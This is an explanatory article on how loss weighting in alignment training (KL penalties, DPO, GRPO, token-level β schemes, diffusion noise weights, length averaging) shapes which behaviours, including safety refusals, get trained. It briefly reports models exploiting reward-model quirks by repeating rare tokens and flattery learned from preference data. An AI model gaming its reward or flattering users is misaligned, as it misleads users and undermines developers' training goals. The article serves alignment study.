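# How loss weighting in alignment training decides which behaviours get aligned

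## What alignment training optimises and where weights enter

Alignment training adjusts a working AI model so that it produces outputs people judge to be good, such as helpful answers, correct code, and refusals where an answer would do harm. It follows pretraining, the much larger stage in which a language model learns to predict text or an image model learns to reproduce pictures. Nearly every alignment method calculates a penalty for each piece of each output, multiplies each penalty by a weight, and changes the model to reduce the total. Loss weighting is the setting of those weights, on purpose or by default. It largely determines which behaviours the training changes and which it leaves roughly as they were.

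### Tokens, losses and gradients

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Given a prompt *x* and the answer so far, the model π assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the answer and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y*, written π(*y* | *x*), is therefore the product of its token probabilities. Its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so training can change the probability of an answer only by changing those terms.

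A loss is a number that is low when the model does what its developers want. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and a training step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the total loss is w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, its gradient is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of L₁ and L₂, so doubling a weight doubles that loss's contribution to the gradient.

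How much a part of the loss matters depends on the size of its gradient as well as its coefficient. A loss with weight 1 and a gradient of length 10 moves the model twice as far as a loss with weight 5 and a gradient of length 1. A part's influence therefore depends on its effective weight, which is its share of the update after accounting for coefficients, averaging, sampling and gradient size.

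### Learning from preferences

Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Developers therefore collect many such choices, from human annotators or from another AI model that follows written instructions. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score *r*. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if answer 1 scores one point higher, and 95% if it scores three points higher. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, a program that marks the answer right or wrong can replace the reward model. The preference signal is the part of the training gradient that comes from such judgements.

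A high score is a risky target by itself. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes models that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scored them highly. The standard remedy is to penalise distance from a reference model, a fixed copy of the model that developers usually take from just before preference training. The objective becomes expected reward minus a penalty:

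$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The log-ratio of an answer is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of 0.69 means that training has doubled the answer's probability. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average log-ratio over answers that the trained model produces. The penalty on this divergence is called the KL constraint, and a larger β (beta) strengthens it, which holds the model closer to the reference. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the constraint keeps the trained model among answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the trained model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

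This objective has an exact solution. Since the KL divergence is an average over the trained model's own answers, reward and penalty fit inside one average. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Apart from a constant for each prompt, that quantity is itself a KL divergence, between π and the reference model with every probability multiplied by exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is

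$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and a refusal earns one more point of reward than compliance. With the same preference data, the optimal model refuses 23% of the time when β = 1, 86% when β = 0.25, and more than 99.9% when β = 0.1.

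The formula contains reward and β only as the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by four has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by four. A β of 0.04 in one project therefore cannot be compared with a β of 0.1 in another without knowing the scale of the rewards. An answer with a probability of one in a million under the reference model needs a reward about 13.8 × β higher to become as likely as an answer that the reference model almost always gives. An answer with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum, so the formula describes a target that the model may not reach.

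Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have removed the KL constraint. Their training runs are longer and need more room to explore, and rewards from checkable answers are harder to exploit.

### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Its loss is the average negative log-probability of the example's tokens:

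$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to different data. Developers normally change the weighting by giving the prompt's tokens a weight of zero, so that the model learns to answer users rather than predict what they type. The method has no rejected answers and, in this basic form, no KL constraint, so only a low learning rate and a short run keep the model near its starting point. The fine-tuned model then usually serves as the reference model for preference training.

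Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around to express the reward in terms of the model: r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). When this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the Z term is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss on the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l:

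$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

The DPO gradient raises the probability of y_w, lowers that of y_l, and scales both changes by β and by a factor between 0 and 1 that is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. With β = 0.1, once the preferred answer's log-ratio leads by 30 nats, the factor has fallen to about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on training. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this factor could make the model degenerate. The factor depends on the model's current ranking and not on how strongly annotators preferred one answer, so narrow and overwhelming preferences start with the same weight. Several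 later variants of DPO were designed to account for preference strength.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the model write a group of G answers to the same prompt and scores each one. The advantage of an answer is how much better it did than the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

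Every token in answer i receives the same advantage, and training maximises

$$J=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{G\,|y_i|}\Big[\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once ρ has moved more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, set β to 0.04 and made one update after each round of sampling, so ρ was 1 at each update and clipping had no effect.

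Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 32 of 64 answers to a prompt are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets +7.9 and each of the others gets about −0.13. If all 64 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the preference signal. Lambert notes that many teams therefore select training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

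*DeepSeekMath* also gives one gradient formula that covers all these methods. It multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by a "gradient coefficient". The methods differ in this coefficient and in where their data come from, so choosing a method partly means choosing how to weight each token's gradient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning. In DPO it is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one, and in GRPO it is the advantage plus a correction from the KL constraint.

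### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images, video and other data by removing noise. Training takes a clean example x₀, mixes it with random noise ε, and asks the network to work out what the noise did. In a common version, which *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) adopts, the mixture is

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

The noise level (or timestep) *t* runs from 0, the clean example, to 1, pure noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, (1 − t)²/t² in this version, falls from 81 at t = 0.1 to 1 at t = 0.5 and about 0.01 at t = 0.9. To generate something new, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The network *v* learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from data to noise, and its loss averages the squared error over noise levels. With a coefficient w(t) for each level, the loss is

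$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p(t)}\Big[w(t)\,\big\|v(x_t,t)-(\varepsilon-x_0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where p(t) is the distribution from which training draws noise levels. On average only the product p(t)·w(t) matters: visiting a noise level twice as often does the same as doubling its coefficient. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) makes the same link from the other side, by turning a suitable weighting function into a probability distribution that sets the importance of each noise level.

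These weights help define a training method. *Less Noise, More Motion* (2026) treats diffusion and flow matching, which have separate names and literatures, as one family whose members differ mainly in their noise schedule and in how they weight the loss over steps. In *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (2023), Kingma and Gao compared common losses with a bound on the likelihood of the data, which weights noise levels uniformly. They found that the popular loss for predicting the noise, though written without a coefficient, weights each noise level by the density with which training samples it. According to *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025), this loss remains in wide use because it gives better-looking images than the uniformly weighted bound.

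### Written weights and implied weights

Weights enter alignment training in three places: the tokens of an answer, the noise levels of a diffusion model, and the objectives a developer wants to satisfy together, such as helpfulness and safety. In each place, some weights are explicitly chosen numbers, while others follow from an averaging rule, a sampling rate or the scale of a reward.

| Place | Explicit weight | Implied weight |
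|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A mask that gives prompt tokens zero; a β that varies with position in the answer | Dividing each answer's loss by its length |
| Noise levels | The coefficient w(t) | The sampling distribution p(t) |
| Objectives | A coefficient on each reward or loss | The number of prompts for each objective; the scale of each reward |

Explicit weights, such as β, are easy to find in a configuration file. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, had another. Preference training had made the model worse at standard language tasks, so its developers added a term, with its own coefficient, that rewarded it for still predicting pretraining text well. Some versions of DPO add a similar term to keep the preferred answer probable in absolute terms, not just more probable than the rejected one.

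Some weights are implicit. If training divides each answer's loss by its own length, a token in a 10-token refusal gets 100 times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token essay. Rescaling rewards also changes the weighting. Many teams rescale them to a standard deviation of one to keep training stable. If the raw rewards had a standard deviation of four, this makes the KL constraint four times as strong relative to the reward, unless someone also divides β by four. Annotators' habits can act as a weight too. Lambert attributes flattery, of which the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an extreme case, partly to preference data that overweight being supportive relative to being accurate.

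The most common implied weight is the make-up of the dataset. Suppose a team has 10,000 coding prompts and 1,000 safety prompts, samples them uniformly and leaves both loss coefficients at 1. An average batch of 110 prompts holds 100 about code and 10 about safety. If the gradients are of similar size, safety receives about 9% of the update, as if the team had balanced the data and weighted coding at 0.91 and safety at 0.09. Few teams would choose those weights explicitly without justifying them. A coefficient of 10 on the safety prompts would restore the balance on average, though ten prompts per batch give a noisy estimate of the safety gradient. Sampling safety prompts ten times as often gives a steadier estimate, but it repeats the same 1,000 prompts, which the model may memorise.

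DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on about 800,000 samples. By Lambert's account, roughly three quarters were reasoning problems and one quarter were general queries, a ratio of three to one. If the reasoning answers were five times as long as the general ones and the loss counted every token equally, the ratio in tokens would be fifteen to one.

Implied weights can also change during a run. Suppose the team with the coding and safety prompts uses GRPO, and the model refuses in every sample on eight of the ten safety prompts in a batch. The answers to each of those eight prompts all score the same, so their advantages are zero and they add nothing to the preference signal. If every coding prompt still produces a mix of good and bad answers, the ratio of coding to safety prompts that contribute to the signal rises from 10:1 to 50:1 without any change to the configuration.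 The coding updates continue to change the model. On those eight safety prompts, the only term left is the KL constraint, if the run has one, and it pulls the model towards the reference model whether or not the reference model refused.

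## Working out what a weight does to the signal and to the KL constraint

The coefficients in a configuration file do not show how much each part of the training data changes the model. Working that out takes four quantities. Group the training items into kinds, such as coding answers and safety answers. With plain gradient descent, the average step is minus the learning rate times a sum with one term for each kind k:

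$$U=\sum_k u_k,\qquad u_k=c_k\,n_k\,a_k\,\bar g_k$$

Here c is the coefficient on the loss, n is the number of items of kind k in an average batch, a is the normaliser that the averaging rule applies to each item, and ḡ is the average gradient per item. The effective weight of kind k is the length of u_k divided by the sum of these lengths over all kinds.

Suppose a batch holds 100 coding answers with a coefficient of 1 and 10 safety answers with a coefficient of 5, and the normaliser is the same for both. If the average gradient has length 1 for coding and 0.2 for safety, the coding and safety terms have lengths 100 and 10. Safety contributes 9% of the update, although its coefficient is five times as large.

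Lengths are a fair guide only when the gradients point in unrelated directions. A more careful measure of each kind's share is the dot product of u_k with U, divided by the squared length of U. The shares add up to 1, and a share can be negative. If the safety gradient in the example points 120 degrees away from the coding gradient, its share is about −4%, so the whole update increases the safety loss. A team can measure the shares by calculating each kind's gradient separately on a few batches.

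Most teams use the Adam optimiser or a close variant, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 therefore changes almost nothing, and only the relative weights of its terms matter.

Gradient size is the easiest of the four quantities to overlook. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for a single token. A language model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. When training raises the log-probability of a token that has probability p, the gradient on that token's logit is 1 − p. The gradients on the other logits are negative, and their sizes also add up to 1 − p. The total size is therefore 2(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.02 when p is 0.99. This total is only a rough guide to the gradient on the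 model's parameters, which also depends on how the network produces the logits.

In supervised fine-tuning, a refusal that the model already gives with near certainty has almost no effective weight, whatever its coefficient. As a safeguard becomes reliable on the training prompts, its gradient shrinks, while the rest of the data keeps changing the parameters the safeguard depends on.

### Sampling rates and reward scales act as weights

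Let training draw item i with probability p_i and multiply its loss by w_i. The expected gradient of one draw is

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\sum_i p_i\,w_i\,g_i$$

Doubling p_i and doubling w_i have the same effect on item i's term, so drawing an item twice as often equals doubling its weight.

Sampling safety prompts more often gives a steadier gradient than increasing the weight on their loss. Suppose batches of 1,000 prompts contain 10 safety prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The safety part of the update then varies by a little under a third of its average size. Multiplying the safety loss by 4 multiplies both the average and the variation by 4. Drawing safety prompts four times as often also quadruples the average but only doubles the variation. The two methods also differ when training draws the same item in two separate steps, because the model has changed by the second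 step and the second gradient is usually smaller.

Reward scale and β also act as a single setting, because the optimal model depends only on the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β.

GRPO contains a less visible version of this. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any change in the overall reward scale, but it also gives each prompt its own effective β, which is β times that standard deviation in units of the original reward. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04 and rewards of 0 or 1, a prompt that the model solves in 32 of 64 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an effective β of 0.02. A prompt that it solves once in 64 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.12 and an effective β of 0.005. The KL penalty is therefore about four times weaker relative to the reward on the harder prompt, an unintended result of the normalisation.

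DPO has no explicit rewards, so the scale depends on how consistently judges prefer one answer to another. If they prefer one answer 95% of the time, its reward under the Bradley-Terry formula is 2.9 points higher than the other's. The log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model must then exceed the other answer's by 2.9/β nats, which is 29 nats when β is 0.1 and 294 nats when β is 0.01.

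Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured this effect in real models in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with different values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own. They also counted how often the trained Mistral model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in unseen pairs.

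| β | Mistral 7B, score | Tulu 2 7B, score | Mistral 7B, preferred answer more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 70.4% |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used with these models, but going one step below the best value clearly did damage. The model kept getting better at ranking the pairs while its answers got worse, so a team that watches only preference accuracy would miss the failure. Liu and colleagues also found that with a smaller β, more tokens have probabilities very different from those in the reference model, which they consider a likely cause of the instability.

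Dutulescu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a newer model, Olmo 3 7B. Standard DPO did best at a β of about 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. Neither result gives a β that can simply be reused in other runs, because the learning rate and run length also limit how far a model moves from the reference model.

### Three places for a weight

A weight can multiply a pair's whole loss, the KL term of a reward objective, or the log-ratios inside the DPO loss. The same weight has a different effect in each place.

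| Where the weight of 2 stands | Effect on the first step | Effect on where training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the loss | Doubles the pair's gradient | None for this pair alone, but the pair counts for more where it competes with others |
| On the KL term | None | Halves the change in the log-odds between two answers |
| On every log-ratio inside DPO | Doubles the pair's gradient | Halves the lead that satisfies the pair |

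Sampling can replace a weight outside the loss. A weight on the KL term has no effect at first, because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The weight begins to matter once the trained model has moved away from the reference model.

A weight inside the DPO loss combines the two effects. With β = 0.1 and no weight, the factor in the DPO gradient that reduces the contribution of well-ranked pairs falls to 0.05 at a lead of 29 nats. A weight of 2 outside the loss doesn't change that point. A weight of 2 inside the loss lowers it to 15 nats, so the pair's gradient starts larger and fades sooner.

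Giving every token the same inside weight only changes β, so the interesting case is a weight that differs from token to token.

### Giving each position its own β

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, start from an objective with a separate reward and a separate β for each position t in the answer:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\big(r_t-\beta_t\,\ell_t\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ_t is the log-ratio of the token at position t.

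Hold the text so far fixed and look only at the choice of the next token. The problem then has the same form as the problem for whole answers, and dividing by −β_t leads to the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_t(y_t)}{\beta_t}\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and one token's reward is 1 point higher. That token's new probability is σ(1/β_t).

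| β at this position | Probability of the better token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 raises the probability by 0.11 and adds 0.08 nats of divergence. Halving it again raises the probability by 0.15 but adds 0.22 nats, a smaller gain per nat. At the optimum, one more nat of divergence would raise the reward by about β points.

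It follows that varying β between positions gives less expected reward for the same total KL. Two positions like the one in the table, with β set to 2 at one and 0.5 at the other, together use 0.36 nats and give an expected reward of 1.50. A single β of about 0.75 at both positions uses the same 0.36 nats and gives 1.58. If the rewards are right and a nat does equal harm everywhere, one β for all positions is the best choice. A position-dependent β therefore needs a justification from outside the reward, for example that the reward is unreliable at some positions or that some positions carry a safeguard.

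Deriving a DPO loss requires rearranging the solution to express the reward: r_t = β_t log(π*/π_ref) + β_t log Z_t. Standard DPO has a single normalising term, which cancels between the two answers. Here there is one at every position, and they do not fully cancel because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the two answers contain different text after the first token at which they differ. They drop the leftover terms and call the resulting loss an approximation.

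The leftover can be large. Suppose an answer begins with token A or token B, which are equally likely and have no reward themselves. A is followed by the choice from the table with β = 0.5, where the better continuation has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. Every continuation of B has a reward of 0. The normalising term is 0.5 × log((1 + e²)/2), or about 0.72, after A and 0 after B. Dropping this difference changes a predicted preference from 67% to 50%.

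The problem arises from looking at each token alone. In the example, A is worth more than B because of what can follow it. Let V_t be the value of the text before position t, meaning the reward minus penalty that the best model can expect from there on. With that future value included, the solution at each position satisfies

$$r_t+V_{t+1}=\beta_t\,\ell^*_t+V_t$$

where ℓ*_t is the token's log-ratio under the optimal model.

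Adding this up over the answer makes all the values cancel except the first, which depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for both answers. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, take this route to argue that β can vary from token to token. The loss becomes

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t\beta_t\,\ell_t(y_w)-\sum_t\beta_t\,\ell_t(y_l)\Big)$$

where ℓ_t(y) is the log-ratio at position t of answer y.

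The cancellation works only if the prompt and the earlier tokens fix β_t before the model generates the next token. Li and colleagues also let β_t depend on that next token, but then one β no longer applies to all the candidate tokens at that position, and the simple solution fails. A fixed schedule meets the condition, such as the larger β that some researchers use on an answer's first few tokens to protect refusals. Weights don't meet it if they depend on the token itself, on later text or on the other answer in the pair.

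### Why a larger weight can mean more movement or less

The weighted loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by β_t, which has two effects that seem to contradict each other. In the table above, a larger β means that the token's probability moves less. But the gradient on the token's log-probability is proportional to β_t, so a larger weight also means a stronger push.

Both statements are correct, because DPO fixes only the weighted sum of the log-ratios and leaves open how the tokens share it. Suppose a preferred answer has two tokens with weights 2 and 1, the log-ratios can move freely, and the pair needs a weighted sum of 1:

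$$2\,\ell_1+1\,\ell_2=1$$

Gradient steps from the reference model move each log-ratio in proportion to its weight, so the log-ratios end at ℓ₁ = 0.4 and ℓ₂ = 0.2. If each token instead has a reward of 0.5, the optimal model has β_tℓ_t = 0.5 at both positions, which gives ℓ₁ = 0.25 and ℓ₂ = 0.5. The loss on this pair is the same in both cases, but the log-ratio with the larger weight moves twice as far as the other in the first case and half as far in the second.

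More data can distinguish between them. If the dataset also contains pairs that differ only in the first token, and judges prefer the better version 62% of the time, fitting those pairs requires 2ℓ₁ = 0.5. Then ℓ₁ is 0.25, and the larger weight means less movement. But few preference datasets contain such pairs, and most record only one judgement per pair. With one judgement, no finite sum minimises the loss, which keeps falling as the lead grows until the run ends. The gradient is therefore the better guide for an ordinary DPO run, and tokens with large weights are likely to move more. This guide is rough because all tokens share the network's parameters, so their log-ratios do not move independently.

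In a run that trains on explicit rewards with a position-dependent KL penalty, however, the weight multiplies only the penalty, so a larger weight keeps the trained model's predictions at that token closer to the reference model's.

### What published methods do

Four recent methods multiply token log-ratios by weights inside DPO, and their developers describe the effect of a larger weight differently.

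| Method | What sets a token's weight | Stated effect of a larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2D-DPO, by Li and colleagues | Ratings of the token's sentence | Larger update |
| Se-DPO, by Zhao and colleagues | The size of the token's log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty | Looser KL constraint |
| Token-weighted DPO with attention | The attention that the token gets from a judging model | Tighter KL constraint and larger update |
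| GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues | For rejected tokens only, a comparison of gradients | Larger downward update |

Dutulescu and colleagues state plainly that reading their weights as a β for each token is not exact.

For 2D-DPO, Li and colleagues had a GPT-4 model rate every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Their code converts each rating from 0 to 4 into a multiplier from 1 to 2, takes a weighted average over the five qualities, and rescales the result so that β averages 0.2. Safety has a weight of only 0.1 in that average, so before rescaling, a sentence with top ratings on all five qualities gets a multiplier of 2, and one with the lowest safety rating but top ratings otherwise gets 1.9. If the unsafe sentence appears in a preferred answer, training still raises its probability, with 95% of the weight it would have with a top safety rating.

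The printed formula also gives higher-rated sentences in a rejected answer a larger multiplier, so it pushes the better sentences down more, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues describe. When a rejected answer has more sentences than the preferred one, they train only on its worst-rated sentences, which reduces the problem.

The measured gains were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, 2D-DPO with Qwen2-7B won 30.3% of comparisons, while standard DPO won 29.4%. With Llama-3-8B, the figures were 27.0% and 25.9%. The margin of error was about two points. The methods differed minimally in safety, perhaps because the starting model already had safety training.

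Se-DPO calls its weight "credit" and defines it as c_t = β/β_t, so a token with more credit has a smaller β_t and can move further from the reference model. Zhao and colleagues then multiply each token's log-ratio by βc_t, but their derivation gives β_t, which equals β/c_t. The loss therefore inverts the credit and, read as a KL constraint, restricts high-credit tokens more tightly. Since tokens with larger weights get larger gradients, an ordinary training run may still move high-credit tokens more, as Zhao and colleagues intended.

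They have a better argument for the weights that does not involve the KL constraint. It treats each token's log-ratio as a noisy measurement of its true reward. For a given total signal, the weighted sum is least noisy when each token's weight is proportional to its true reward divided by its noise variance. If two tokens each have a true reward of 1 and noise variances of 1 and 4, changing their weights from 1 each to 1.6 and 0.4 keeps the total signal at 2 and cuts the variance of the sum from 5 to 3.2.

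The true rewards and variances are unknown, so Zhao and colleagues use the size of the current log-ratio in place of the reward and the reference model's uncertainty in place of the variance. A small network converts these two numbers into credit. It learns from the preference loss, not the variance, so its weights may not follow the formula. Feedback is also possible, since a token with a large log-ratio can gain credit, which can make its log-ratio larger still.

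Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on preferences from two reward models separately. With one, Se-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.8% under standard DPO to 50.6%, and the Arena-Hard win rate from 36.2% to 43.3%, but the score on MT-Bench, which rates answers in short conversations out of 10, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. With the other, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.4, with low scores in mathematics (3.9), reasoning (4.5) and coding (4.6) and a high score in writing (9.6). Redistributing the weights seems to have helped open-ended answers and hurt exact ones, though Zhao and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

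Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the reference model which of two answers is better. They then weight each token by how much attention the model gives it when producing its one-word verdict. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. The weights average 1 within each answer, but with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the heaviest token in a typical preferred answer of 357 tokens has a weight of about 33. With β set to 0.005, that token has an effective β of about 0.16, while many other tokens have almost no constraint.

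They give both readings of a weight. When discussing the objective, they focus on the penalty and write that important tokens need a tighter constraint because the model has most to gain there by exploiting errors in the reward. When analysing the gradient, they focus on the update and write that the model learns more on these tokens. The loss alone does not determine which effect prevails.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective has no exact solution, and they derive a limit on the error. The limit grows as the weights become more uneven and the answers get longer. With weights as uneven as theirs, it exceeds the largest possible error unless training hardly changes any token's probability, so it offers no practical assurance.

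The results varied by benchmark. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method scored 60.8% on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, compared with 49.0% for standard DPO, but on Arena-Hard it scored 52.1% and DPO scored 54.0%. Starting from a less trained version of the model, it was slightly behind DPO on the same AlpacaEval measure and 11 points ahead on Arena-Hard.

The scores for 2D-DPO, Se-DPO and the attention method come mainly from tests of how well a model follows ordinary instructions. They give no evidence on whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after training that shifts loss weight between tokens.

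### Loosening the constraint on critical tokens

A small experiment outside DPO used a position-dependent KL penalty, and the direction of its effect is clear. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise.

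Most of the model's output was already correct. Its failures came from a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the longer number as if it had the familiar length. An error on one of these tokens almost always made the result wrong, and the model's predictions were much less certain there than elsewhere. A standard KL penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour at these tokens.

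Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty on each token by the pretrained model's certainty, raised to a chosen power:

$$\text{weight}_t=\Big(\frac{H_{\max}-H_t}{H_{\max}}\Big)^{k}$$

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty in nats, and H_max is the entropy when all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 20 characters, a model split evenly between two of them has a certainty of 0.77. The token keeps 77% of the penalty if k is 1 and 7% if k is 10. A token that the model predicts with near certainty keeps almost all of the penalty with either value of k.

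The model with the weighted penalty learned eight-digit addition much better than the model with the standard one. Its probability of choosing correctly at two critical tokens rose and stayed high, while under the standard penalty that probability often fell back to its starting level. The gain held for a wide range of k values.

This result comes from one small model on one task with a perfectly reliable reward. The weighting doesn't help where the pretrained model is confidently wrong, because the full penalty then keeps the model close to its error. Since certainty never exceeds 1, the weighting can only reduce the total penalty. A comparison with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would show how much of the gain came from where the penalty was reduced, rather than from its lower average.

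Huang and colleagues argue for tightening the constraint on important tokens, which is the opposite of the advice to loosen it on critical ones. The choice depends on how reliable the reward is at those tokens. When the task is adding numbers, a program can check the result, so extra freedom leads to correct answers. A learned reward model can be wrong, and extra freedom then makes its errors easier to exploit. If the reference model is evenly split between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it, the first word of the answer is an uncertain token. A certainty-weighted penalty is weakest there, so the reward largely determines whether the trained model refuses.

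## Averaging the loss over short and long answers

Because answers differ in length, training needs an aggregation rule to turn the losses on all their tokens into one number. Three rules are common. With G answers and a loss L_{i,t} on token t of answer i, they are

$$\text{per answer:}\quad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}L_{i,t}$$

$$\text{per token:}\quad \frac{1}{\sum_j |y_j|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}L_{i,t}$$

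$$\text{fixed length:}\quad \frac{1}{G\,M}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}L_{i,t}$$

GRPO originally used the per-answer average. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system for reasoning models, replaced it with the per-token average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed the third rule in a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, where M is a constant such as the maximum answer length.

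Suppose a batch contains a 20-token refusal and a 400-token helpful answer with equal advantages, and M is 1,000.

| Rule | Weight of a refusal token | Weight of a helpful-answer token | Refusal's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 0.025 | 0.00125 | 50% |
| Per token | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 4.8% |
| Fixed length | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 4.8% |

With a 20-token refusal and a 400-token helpful answer, per-answer averaging gives the refusal half of the total weight, while per-token averaging gives it 20/420, or about 5%. Dividing by a fixed length produces the same split as per-token averaging because, as Lambert notes, both rules treat all tokens alike. But the per-token divisor depends on the lengths of the other answers. If helpful answers grow to 800 tokens during the run, the weight of each refusal token roughly halves under per-token averaging and stays the same under the fixed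 length. The refusal's share of the total falls to 2.4% under both. A coefficient of 20 on refusals would have balanced the two answers at first, but after this growth it would have to be 40.

The 5% figure also depends on which answers share a divisor. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of training methods for AI agents, defines the per-token average over the whole batch. The formula in *DAPO* averages first over the answers to each prompt and then over prompts. If the refusal and the helpful answer respond to different prompts, the *DAPO* formula gives each prompt the same weight, however long its answers are. Only the code that computes the divisor shows which version a run uses.

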